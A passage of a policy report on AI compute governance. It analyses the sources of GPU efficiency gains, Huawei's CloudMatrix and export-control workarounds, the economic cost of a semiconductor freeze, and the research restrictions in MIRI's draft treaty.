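### Where a thousandfold gain came from

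*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares Nvidia's K20X of 2012, which performed about 4 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, a Blackwell chip that performs 20,000 trillion. The table gives Dally's breakdown. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and sparsity here means skipping multiplications by zero.

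| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2x |
| Product of these factors | 1,000x | 4,800x |
| Ratio of the chips' rated speeds | about 1,000x | about 5,100x |

The factors multiply to roughly the right totals. Speed doubled about twelve times from the K20X to the B200, and better manufacturing accounted for about one and a half of those doublings.

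The totals compare 32-bit operations on the K20X with 4-bit operations on the B200, and a 4-bit operation does much less work. Total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure that multiplies speed by bit length, rose only about 320x if sparsity is left out. Dally puts the gain in work per unit of energy at 1,250x, which implies that the B200 also draws about four times as much power.

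Dally probably also gives manufacturing too little credit, because he measures its contribution by energy alone. In a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) says that wires at the 4 nm node are a little less than three times as close together as at 28 nm. Up to nine times as many circuits can therefore fit in the same area, and some of the circuits he credits to design needed that space.

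The step from the H100 to Blackwell is a better guide to progress under a node freeze, because Nvidia moved only from a 5 nm process to a 4 nm one. By Dally's figures, manufacturing contributed 1.2x of a fivefold gain. Each GPU in the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips, performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which is 2.5 times the H100's speed. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* puts the cost of owning and running each GPU at about 1.6 times the H100's. On rated speeds, buyers therefore got about 1.6 times as much 16-bit computing per dollar, and about three times as much if they could also switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

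### Which gains are left

Making GPU instructions more complex can save little more energy. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs, while a single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5. Nvidia's tensor cores perform 128 operations with one instruction, which spreads that overhead across more arithmetic. In current GPUs, the overhead is 11% of the energy used for arithmetic, so eliminating it would save about a tenth of the two combined.

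Sparsity might double speed once or twice more. Nvidia's version requires two out of every four parameters to be zero. Developers remove the parameters closest to zero and retrain the model so that the others compensate. Dally spent years trying to exploit zeros scattered at random, but the hardware for finding and sorting them added too much overhead. Further speedups require removing more than half of a model's parameters without making it worse.

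Number formats can halve only twice more, from four bits to two and then to one. Chip designers can keep adding dies for longer, but each die uses about as much silicon as the last.

In 2024 Dally nevertheless expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, more sparsity and less data movement. If that gain also made computing ten times cheaper, hardware could keep improving at the recent rate of 49% a year for almost six years without a new node. The price of computing would then hardly be affected during the first five years of a node freeze. Dally works for a company that sells new chips, so he may be too optimistic. He also concedes that the next step in number formats will be harder than the earlier ones.

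### Lower-precision arithmetic

Multiplying two binary numbers works like long multiplication by hand, with every digit of one number multiplied by every digit of the other. Halving the number of bits in both numbers therefore cuts the energy needed to about a quarter. In Dally's figures for an older process, multiplying 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying 8-bit ones takes 0.2.

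A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, which limits its accuracy. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so that the available values fit that group closely. This raises the storage needed to 4.5 bits per number. The software also cuts off the few extreme values, which leaves more of the 16 values for the range where most numbers lie. Dally says this step alone makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

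Chips that support NVFP4 are already on sale. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the latest version of Blackwell performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second per chip, up from 10,000 trillion in the GB200, but is no faster at 8 or 16 bits. Chips without the newest formats can also benefit from lower precision. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) converted the DeepSeek-R1 model to 8-bit whole numbers for Huawei's Ascend 910, which lacks hardware for the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses. The converted model's accuracy across 16 benchmarks was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

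Laboratory chips have been more efficient. A 5 nm test chip from Nvidia's researchers performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, about ten times Dally's 8-bit figure for the H100. But the chip measured only 0.153 square millimetres, and half of its input values were zero. It also reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly, so a product run this way would need much more silicon to do the same work in the same time.

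Lower precision also weakens a cap on TPP, which is operations per second multiplied by bit length. The GB200's chip has the same TPP, 40,000, at 16, 8 and 4 bits, so developers could get four times as many operations per second from a legal chip by switching from 16 bits to 4. Regulators could close this gap by also capping operations per second, regardless of precision.

### Chiplets and wafer-scale chips

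A lithography machine can print a die only up to a certain size. To build a larger processor, manufacturers make several dies, or chiplets, and connect them inside one package. The B200 has two dies of the maximum size, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes a second, and software treats them as a single GPU. Huawei's Ascend 910 also has two dies.

Dally admits that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting the pair of dies as one chip. Doubling the silicon doubles performance but doesn't improve performance per square millimetre. The advantage is that data moves between the dies much faster than between separate packages. Heat is the main obstacle. The H100 uses 700 watts, a GB200 chip uses 1,200, and the GB300 version uses 1,400.

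The American company Cerebras takes this approach to its limit and sells processors made from almost a whole wafer. Each measures 46,225 square millimetres, compared with 826 for Nvidia's A100. Data can stay on the wafer, which saves a lot of energy. Dally estimates that reading a 32-bit word from memory elsewhere on a large chip takes about 50 picojoules, compared with 640 from memory outside the chip.

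On-chip memory takes up too much space for this to work with every model. TSMC's 3 nm memory cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres per bit, so half a wafer would hold at most about 140 gigabytes, even if the wiring took up no room. A single GB300 chip has 278 gigabytes of memory beside it. Operators of wafer-scale machines must therefore split the largest models across several wafers or bring in parameters from outside. Since on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking, a node freeze would barely change this limit.

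### Stacked memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses the same problem more cheaply. Manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stacks next to the processor, where thousands of short connections carry data in parallel. HBM helps most when a model generates text, because memory speed limits how fast it can do so.

HBM has improved quickly. Nvidia lists total memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second for the GB200 NVL72, or 8 terabytes a second per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists 19.2 terabytes a second for the successor chip, the R200. For a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters, that increase raises the maximum speed per user from 80 tokens a second to 192. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would double both speeds.

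The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main obstacle. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before the United States restricted exports to China, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. Most of the stacks came from Samsung. At the time, the Chinese memory maker CXMT was a year away from producing meaningful quantities.

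Patel and colleagues also describe a way around the ban, which covered loose memory stacks but not memory already packaged with a weak processor. They say firms in Taiwan attached Samsung's memory to a cheap 16 nm die and shipped the package to China, where buyers could melt the solder and recover the memory. Huawei has since announced chips with memory under its own brand names, HiBL and HiZQ. The faster version reaches 4 terabytes a second, half the GB200's bandwidth.

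### Optical links between chips

Electrical signals fade quickly in copper cables. The trade journalist 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, puts the practical limit for Nvidia's fast copper links at about a metre, which is why Nvidia packs 72 GPUs tightly into one rack. An optical link sends the signal as light through glass fibre, so chips many metres apart can work together almost as closely as adjacent chips.

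Huawei already sells systems that rely on such links. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks, and Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth falls by less than 3% when chips communicate between servers instead of within one. Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because, according to Patel and colleagues, the optical parts made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

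Reliability remains an obstacle for large clusters. 陶 writes that Meta's 16,000-chip cluster stopped 419 times in 54 days while training Llama 3.1, nearly eight times a day. CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, and any of them can fail.

### Computing with light or inside memory

Optical links only carry data, whereas a photonic processor would also calculate with light. To multiply two numbers, it could represent one by the brightness of a beam and the other by the fraction of light that a component lets through. The brightness of the light coming out then represents their product. A detector can add several products at once by measuring their beams together.

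Doing arithmetic with light could cut only part of an accelerator's energy use, because moving data also takes energy. In one of Nvidia's experimental accelerators, arithmetic took 47% of the energy and moving data took nearly all the rest. If light did the arithmetic without using any energy, the accelerator would still use more than half as much energy as before. A photonic chip would also use energy to convert numbers into light and back, and it would still need electronic memory.

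Computing inside memory reduces the energy used to move data. In one version, each memory cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage that represents an input, the current through the cell represents the input times the parameter, and currents on a shared wire add up. The chip never has to move the parameters. In Nvidia's accelerator, eliminating the energy used to move data would cut total energy use by about half. The saving would be far larger where a chip reads each parameter from outside memory and uses it only once. But analogue currents are noisy, and converting them into digital numbers takes energy and space.

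Neither approach has displaced GPUs for large AI models. According to a summary published with his 2026 lecture, Dally considers computing without silicon not yet competitive, though photonic and in-memory chips can also use silicon. PauseAI wants governments to consider limiting photonic chips. A limit would be easy to impose now, before an industry grows up around them, but it would prevent very little in the near term.

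### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix shows how far a company can get by using many weaker chips. Its Ascend 910C chips use 7 nm processes, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process. The table compares CloudMatrix with the GB200 NVL72, excluding sparsity. The power figures come from Shilov, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the 8-bit figure for Huawei follows from Zuo and colleagues' results. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

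| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Petaflops at 16 bits | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Petaflops at 8 bits | about 580 | 360 | 1.6 |
| Petaflops in the shortest format | about 580 (8-bit) | 720 (4-bit) | 0.8 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop at 16 bits | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.3 |

Huawei's chip is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's, but the whole system is 1.7 times as fast at 16 bits. It also has 3.6 times as much memory, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the power gap slightly higher, at 4.1x. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* notes that Nvidia's system does better in narrower formats and overtakes Huawei's at 4 bits.

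A chip's rated speed is of little use unless software can take advantage of it. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, each Ascend chip generated 1,943 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 for each of its Nvidia H800s, but it was serving customers, while Huawei ran a controlled test. When Huawei required each answer to be generated more than three times as fast, total output per chip fell to 538 tokens a second.

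At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a CloudMatrix running all year costs about $360,000 more to power than an NVL72, which wouldn't deter a government. The chips are harder to obtain. Patel and colleagues write that every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government and outside analysts had examined contained dies from TSMC, which Huawei obtained through another company despite sanctions. The system also uses memory from Samsung, so it is poor evidence that China could have built it alone.

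It is better evidence of what a country could do with chips it already has. 陶 reports that customers have installed more than 750 of these systems. Together they would contain about 288,000 chips, match the theoretical 16-bit computing power of 225,000 H100s, and draw about 420 megawatts.

In 2025 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company would meet demand by building large systems on the process nodes available to mainland China, according to Huawei. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* reports that Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, connects up to 8,192 chips in about 160 cabinets. But in September 2026 Xu said Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for China. Because this strategy needs five chips to do the work of one or two, factory capacity limits it first, so a limit on chip output would hurt it much more than a node freeze would.

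Huawei also expects better chips. Tom's Hardware lists 1 petaflop at 8 bits for the current Ascend 950 and a provisional 7.2 petaflops for the Ascend 980 in 2029. That would exceed the GB200's 5 petaflops per chip. If Huawei achieved it without EUV machines, that would be strong evidence that a node freeze can't stop chips from improving, but so far it is only Huawei's plan.

### What a freeze could reach

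HBM is the easiest of these technologies to add to a hardware freeze. Few companies can make it, and inspectors can see it in a finished package. BIS already treats it as a mark of an AI chip. A treaty could limit the bandwidth of each stack and the number of stacks per package, and apply both limits to memory makers and chip designers. Limits on memory makers would also cover stacks that buyers later remove from other products.

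Other technologies offer a weaker hold or none:

| Route | Stage | Where a freeze could act |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision arithmetic | On sale down to 4 bits | Only by blocking new chip designs; software can convert models for existing chips |
| Chiplets | On sale | Packaging plants could limit the number of dies per package |
| Stacked memory | On sale | The few memory makers |
| Wafer-scale chips | On sale | The fab that makes the wafers |
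| Optical links | On sale | Transceiver makers, but ordinary data centres need the same parts |
| Photonic and in-memory computing | Mainly in laboratories | Fabs could refuse to make such chips |

Packaging plants are worth controlling, but a limit on dies per package would only partly work. Joining dies doesn't require EUV machines, so more companies could learn to do it. Buyers can also connect separate packages instead, as in CloudMatrix. Optical parts are even harder to restrict because China makes good networking equipment domestically.

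Better number formats, instructions and uses of sparsity come from design knowledge, which equipment controls cannot take away. Much of this knowledge is already public. Nvidia's researchers published a method of scaling small groups of numbers in 2021, and Dally and a colleague described how to remove most of a network's connections in 2015. A ban on chip-design research would come too late to keep these ideas secret and would be as hard to enforce as a ban on algorithms research.

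Governments could still stop new chip designs from being manufactured. Designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, according to Dally's lecture, and even a finished design is useless until a fab makes it. A treaty could bar fabs from making any AI chip whose design inspectors had not approved. Inspectors would compare the masks with the approved designs, which would block new number formats and instructions without policing what engineers know.

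Existing chips would keep getting faster through better software. Dally says Nvidia's programmers made the H100 2.5 to 3 times faster on standard benchmarks in the six months after its first results, without changing the hardware. Such gains eventually run out for any one chip, but a rule enforced at the fab can't prevent them.

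## What a semiconductor freeze would cost the wider economy

Better chips have made AI cheaper, but they have also improved phones, weather forecasts and medical equipment. A hardware freeze would prevent some further gains like these. Economists have long measured how much computers add to growth, so they can at least estimate the loss.

### How cheaper chips raise output

Growth accounting is a method of dividing economic growth among its sources. One source is equipment. When computers get cheaper, firms buy more computing for each hour that their employees work, and this adds to growth in output per hour:

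contribution = share of income earned by the equipment × growth in equipment per hour worked

If computers earn 1% of all income and computing per hour grows 20% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth.

The chip industry also raises the economy's output directly by making more from the same labour and equipment, which economists call total factor productivity growth. To calculate how much this adds to economic growth, economists multiply the industry's productivity growth by its sales as a share of the economy's output. An industry with sales equal to 1% of output and productivity growth of 14% a year adds 0.14 percentage points to annual economic growth.

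Cheap computing also lets other industries find new products and methods. This benefit is the hardest part to measure because it appears as productivity growth in those industries, mixed with gains from their other improvements. Retail trade, for example, made the second-largest contribution to American productivity growth from 1997 to 2024, and cheap computing may explain some of that contribution.

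### What computers have added to growth

*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimates the first two effects for American business outside farming. The table gives them in percentage points of yearly growth in output per hour. IT here means computers, communication equipment, the chips inside them, and software.

| Source of growth | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
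|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using more IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Productivity in making chips | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Productivity in making other IT | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| All IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Total growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

IT accounted for about half of productivity growth in the first two periods and two-fifths in the last. The economist Dale Jorgenson, who helped develop growth accounting, found that investment in capital had raised growth by nearly a percentage point since 1995, and that IT accounted for more than half of the increase (Jorgenson 2001).

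The US Bureau of Economic Analysis now publishes accounts based on Jorgenson's method. BEA (2026) finds that makers of computers and electronics contributed 0.169 of the 0.65 percentage points of yearly growth in total factor productivity between 1997 and 2024. That is about a quarter of the growth, from an industry that produced only about 1.5% of the economy's output by value.

Most growth comes from sources other than better chips, so these figures do not imply that growth would collapse without them. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels (2016) conclude in *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar U.S. Economic Growth* that by far the largest part of American growth came from adding more labour and capital of established kinds. Under a node freeze or a performance cap, firms could still buy more of today's computers.

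The estimates for chipmaking probably miss some of the benefit. Much of the industry has moved abroad, and a productivity gain at a Taiwanese fab doesn't count as American productivity. Americans still benefit when they buy the cheaper chips, but that gain is counted under the use of IT. Gains at American companies that design chips and pay others to make them may also be counted elsewhere, because statisticians often classify these companies as wholesalers.

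### The dispute over chip prices

To measure productivity in chipmaking, economists need to know how fast the price of a given amount of processing falls. The official American index tracks the posted price of the same chip over time. This works if chipmakers cut the prices of old chips when better ones arrive. During the 2000s Intel, which dominated the microprocessor market, largely stopped cutting its posted prices. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the index then became biased, because buyers kept getting better chips for their money.

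Byrne and colleagues' alternative to the official price index is a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for performance and other features. Their index fell 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while they put the official index's decline at 8% a year. Processing that cost $100 at the start would cost $6 after five years by their index and $66 by the official one.

The difference matters for a freeze because a faster fall in prices implies that better chips contributed more to growth. The table's figure of 0.14 points for 2004–12 already uses an early version of the hedonic index. Official prices would give a lower figure and make a freeze appear less costly.

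### Weather, oil and proteins

National averages don't show which activities a freeze would hurt most. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with performance in chess, Go and three economically important fields. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance across the five.

| Field | Effect of ten times more computing power |
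|---|---|
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | Average temperature error falls by 0.33°F |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points |
| Predicting the shape of a protein | Accuracy rises by 6.7 points out of 100 |

In each field, steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing power. A weather service needs ten times as much computing power to cut its error by another third of a degree. If computing doesn't get cheaper, that means roughly ten times the hardware budget.

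The American weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power by about 48% a year from 1956 to 2017, a rate that multiplies it about 50 times in ten years. If a freeze kept its computing power flat for a decade, its three-day temperature forecasts would be off by about 0.6°F more than if that growth had continued. Their average error was 3.0°F in 2017, down from 5.8°F in 1972. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy, though a freeze would leave most of that value intact.

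The evidence for weather is much better than for the other two fields. The protein estimate rests on five models, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the team reviewed reported enough about computing power. The oil estimate covers only BP. The team had planned to include three other companies but had too little data for two and didn't trust the data for the third. In the BP data, the success rate falls 14 percentage points a year if computing power stays the same, because BP drills the easier wells first. Taken literally, this result means BP would have to double its computing power every year just to maintain its success rate, so it can't be a reliable guide to the next decade.

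### AI in the growth figures for 2025 and 2026

AI now affects American growth mainly through spending on data centres and equipment. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

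*Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that some economists think AI spending accounted for half or more of American growth in 2025, while others think it contributed very little. The main dispute is over imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add $100 spent on imported chips to investment and then subtract the same $100 as imports.

In the Federal Reserve research note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) try to allow for this by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting an estimate for imports. They find a meaningful contribution from 2025 to early 2026, but it varied a lot between quarters because imports offset much of the investment whenever they rose sharply. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) similarly finds that AI investment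 made a big contribution in the third quarter of 2026, but that it looks more modest after subtracting imports.

There is little sign yet that AI has made the whole economy more productive. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. That measure grew 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%. In BEA's accounts, nine of the eleven industries that use AI most had faster productivity growth than the whole economy from 2021 to 2024, but nobody has shown that AI was the cause.

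Present productivity figures are weak evidence of what a ten-year freeze would prevent, though advocates could cite them to argue that the world would give up little. The gains from a major new technology usually come years after the investment, as Soto and colleagues point out, and few firms use AI intensively so far.

### What a ten-year freeze would cost

If chip progress adds *c* percentage points a year to productivity growth, a freeze of *T* years leaves output lower at the end by about

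c × T percent

The table applies this to a ten-year freeze, with values of *c* from Byrne and colleagues. The rows for chips and computers add together their estimates for productivity in making chips, productivity in making computers, and firms' use of more computers. The dollar figures assume annual output of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States.

| What the freeze stops | c | Output lost by year ten | Loss in that year |
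|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gains in chipmaking, at the 2004–12 rate | 0.14 | 1.4% | $420 billion |
| All gains from chips and computers, at the 2004–12 rate | 0.30 | 3.0% | $900 billion |
| All gains from chips and computers, at the 1995–2004 rate | 0.92 | 9.2% | $2.8 trillion |
| All gains from IT, at the 1995–2004 rate | 1.50 | 15% | $4.5 trillion |

The last row is surely too high, because programmers would keep writing better software for existing chips. The first row is a better guide to a node freeze, which would leave designers free to improve chips at existing nodes. For a freeze on all hardware progress, the second row seems most reasonable. In BEA's figures for 1997 to 2024, computer hardware's contribution as capital plus productivity growth among makers of computers and electronics gives almost the same *c*, about 0.29. Firms would also keep buying more of today's computers,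 which would make the loss smaller.

Recent figures are lower still. From 2021 to 2024, computer hardware contributed only 0.04 points a year as capital, and productivity in manufacturing fell slightly. But these data end before most of the AI boom.

However, the rows for chips and computers leave out new uses in other industries. In one projection by Byrne and colleagues, IT improves faster than expected and raises productivity growth from 1.80% to 2.47% a year. About 0.27 percentage points of that increase come from their assumption that other industries would innovate more as a result. If a freeze had an equal and opposite effect, *c* in the second row would rise from 0.30 to 0.57, and the loss in the tenth year would be about $1.7 trillion.

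The table also leaves out the possibility that AI itself transforms the economy. In the story that accompanies Plan A, AI produces double-digit and even triple-digit yearly growth, according to Astral Codex Ten. If that is realistic, a ten-year delay would cost far more than any row in the table. But any policy that delayed powerful AI, including a cap on training, would have this cost, so it isn't a reason to prefer one of these policies to another.

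### Who would pay under each measure

A node freeze would affect every product that uses the newest chips. Phone makers would lose the power savings of TSMC's A14 node. Many of the chips in cars come from older nodes that a freeze wouldn't affect, but driver-assistance systems would be limited to today's best processors. A freeze could also affect navigation, medical and industrial equipment, which contains a lot of electronics. Armies would go without better processors too. A universal freeze would apply to all of them equally, but a country that relies on technology to offset a smaller army would lose more than its rivals.

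These losses would build up slowly, and most people might not notice them. People would keep the phones they have, but next year's phone would be less of an improvement. Some chipmakers might even benefit for a while, because they could keep selling chips made on today's nodes without paying for new fabs. Their advantage would shrink as competitors caught up.

A performance cap or a production moratorium would mainly hurt AI companies and their suppliers, and a moratorium would do so immediately. According to Ovide, analysts expected the biggest technology companies to spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about 2.3% of a $30 trillion economy. If all of this spending were in the United States and half of it went to imports, a moratorium that stopped it entirely would lower GDP by about 1.2% before any knock-on effects. By the lowest estimate in the table, a node freeze would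 take more than eight years to do as much damage.

The true figure could be lower, because the companies spend some of the money abroad and some on things other than AI, and they would still need buildings and power for their existing chips. It could also be higher. Investors have paid a great deal for AI companies because they expect growth, so a moratorium would probably also cause a sharp fall in share prices. Scher and colleagues accept that even their milder agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

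A moratorium would make existing chips scarcer, so the companies that own them could charge more to rent them out. The scarcity would hurt new companies, which mostly rent, and scientists, who often use the same hardware. The oil company Eni's supercomputer, for example, contains 3,200 Nvidia GPUs. Governments could exempt weather services and laboratories, but inspectors would then have to check that nobody used the exempt chips for AI.

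Part of American AI spending goes to imports, so it adds less to American GDP than one would think from the headlines, and a moratorium would badly hurt Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC in Taiwan would lose its orders for AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues, and they dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Many of these sales would end within months.

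The Netherlands would lose mainly through ASML. At current average prices, the ordinary EUV machines ASML hopes to sell in 2028 would be worth around €26 billion. A node freeze that still allowed these sales would cost the company little at first, but would eventually make ASML's research on better machines worthless. A production moratorium would remove much of the reason to expand. ASML's current EUV sales come to only a few percent of what the technology companies spend on AI. The other parties could afford to compensate the Netherlands, but compensating Taiwan and South Korea would cost them much more.

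### The electricity bill

If chips stop becoming more efficient, the electricity needed for a given amount of computing stops falling. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about $880 million of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If operations per unit of energy kept doubling every 2.7 years, the same work would need about 77 megawatts after ten years and cost $67 million. A complete halt to efficiency gains would therefore cost about $810 million in the tenth year for every gigawatt of today's computing. Node improvements at TSMC's current pace would cut power use to about a third by then, so a node freeze would cost about $580 million for the same gigawatt.

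If demand for computing rose tenfold over ten years, that one-gigawatt data centre would need ten gigawatts at today's efficiency, but less than one if efficiency kept improving at its past rate. A production moratorium would avoid this increase because nobody could add chips. Under a node freeze, companies would keep adding chips, and electricity supply might limit growth before chip production did.

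### How much risk a freeze would have to remove

Proponents reply that these costs are small compared with the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Governments already require strict safeguards against nuclear accidents and other dangers that Scher and colleagues consider hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly.

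This argument is strong, but the relevant figure is how much a freeze would reduce the risk. The minimum reduction that justifies the cost is

fall in probability = cost of the freeze ÷ loss from the catastrophe

Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy all future American output, which is worth 50 times one year's output if the future is discounted at two percentage points more than the economy's growth rate. At *c* = 0.30, a ten-year freeze lowers output by an average of 1.5% over the decade, for a total loss of 15% of one year's output. That is 0.3% of the loss from the catastrophe. If the economy never makes up the lost ground, the freeze costs about ten times as much, because output also stays 3% lower after the freeze.

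| c | Fall in risk needed if the economy catches up at once | Fall in risk needed if the loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.14 points | about 1.4 points |
| 0.30 | 0.3 points | about 3 points |
| 0.92 | 0.9 points | about 9 points |
| 1.50 | 1.5 points | about 15 points |

The calculation counts only lost output. Most people would pay far more to avoid extinction than the value of the output it would destroy, so the true thresholds for extinction are lower. A smaller catastrophe raises the threshold. If it permanently reduced output by a tenth, a freeze would have to prevent ten times as much risk as the calculation requires for extinction. At *c* = 0.30 with a permanent loss, that means 30 percentage points, which few people would think possible.

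The starting level of risk is also disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. If the risk were 1%, a freeze that permanently lowered output by 3% would fail the test even if it eliminated the risk, unless people valued survival at several times the output it protects.

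The benefit a freeze adds to other measures also has to justify its cost. Suppose the risk is 10% and a treaty that caps training runs would cut it to 5%. Adding a hardware freeze could then lower the risk by at most five more percentage points, and probably by much less.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, and that blocking even a little progress causes avoidable poverty and death. He also expects that during a delay, alignment research would reduce the danger from AI, but the danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics would build up. He thinks AI could help with those other dangers, so at some point further delay would do more harm than good. He guesses that this point is decades away, which would leave room for a ten-year freeze.

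The case for a node freeze is weakest, because at TSMC's current pace a ten-year freeze would gain only about one extra year. If the economy never recovered the loss, that year would have to cut the risk of losing everything by about 1.4 percentage points to be worth it, even at the lowest estimate of *c*. This might be realistic if researchers were close to solving alignment when time ran out. A production moratorium costs more at the start, but it could remove more risk per dollar lost because it restricts AI directly and leaves most other industries alone, provided that algorithmic progress also slowed.

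## Restricting research on more efficient algorithms

Freezing hardware gains little time if algorithms keep improving 3x a year. Governments can't physically secure an algorithm as they could a lithography machine, so they would have to restrict what researchers study or publish. MIRI's draft agreement is the only proposal for a freeze that spells out such a rule, in Article VIII.

### What Article VIII would forbid

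Scher and colleagues limit the article to research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers:

- ways of training general-purpose AI that would make it significantly more capable or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs
- ways of training a model across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or of evading the training thresholds
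- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Besides keeping compute scarce, the ban on more efficient chips is meant to stop data centres from becoming easier to hide, because such chips use less electricity for the same work.

Research on a specific application would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for particular tasks.

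Research that falls under the article is either controlled or prohibited. Researchers may do controlled work, but their government must monitor it and let international officials review it. Governments must prevent prohibited work by anyone on their territory, and they must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The list is long because a company could otherwise split a project between countries, for instance by hiring someone abroad to operate chips in a third country.

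The Research Controls division, part of the agreement's technical body, would decide which research is controlled and which is prohibited. Each member state would send a representative. The body's director could use the thirty-day emergency power to change these classifications immediately. The United States or China could use its veto in the Executive Council to protect research in which its own companies excel.

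Under a separate rule, training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. This reverses the default in Article VIII, which allows any technique that officials haven't restricted. The list covers algorithms and ways of selecting and generating training data. It doesn't cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts, although Miotti cites new prompting techniques as one reason compute thresholds must keep falling.

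### Three test cases

An optimiser is the rule that a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters. Suppose a researcher finds one that cuts the computation needed for training by a fifth. The text of Article VIII seems to allow this, because the reduction isn't dramatic. But five independent savings of this size would cut the computation needed about threefold, as much as a year of progress at the usual rate. The commentary by Scher and colleagues is stricter than their text, and would prohibit all research that might make AI more efficient to train. That reading would ban the optimiser, along with much ordinary machine-learning research. It would also affect people with no interest in general-purpose AI, since an optimiser developed on small image models may work just as well on a language model.

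A compression method is harder to classify. It shrinks a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, for instance by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Suppose researchers at a hospital develop one for a model that reads X-rays. Medical research is exempt, and the method does not affect training. However, it might also work on a general-purpose language model and let the same chips run more copies of it, and the commentary counts more efficient inference as algorithmic progress. The method should probably be treated as controlled research, so that the hospital could use its smaller model but officials would review the method before anyone published it.

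A technique for training one model across distant data centres is clearly illegal if it works outside monitored facilities. It may save no computation, but it would let a developer combine many small clusters that inspectors had not found. Even this ban would have a downside, because hospitals use related techniques to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records.

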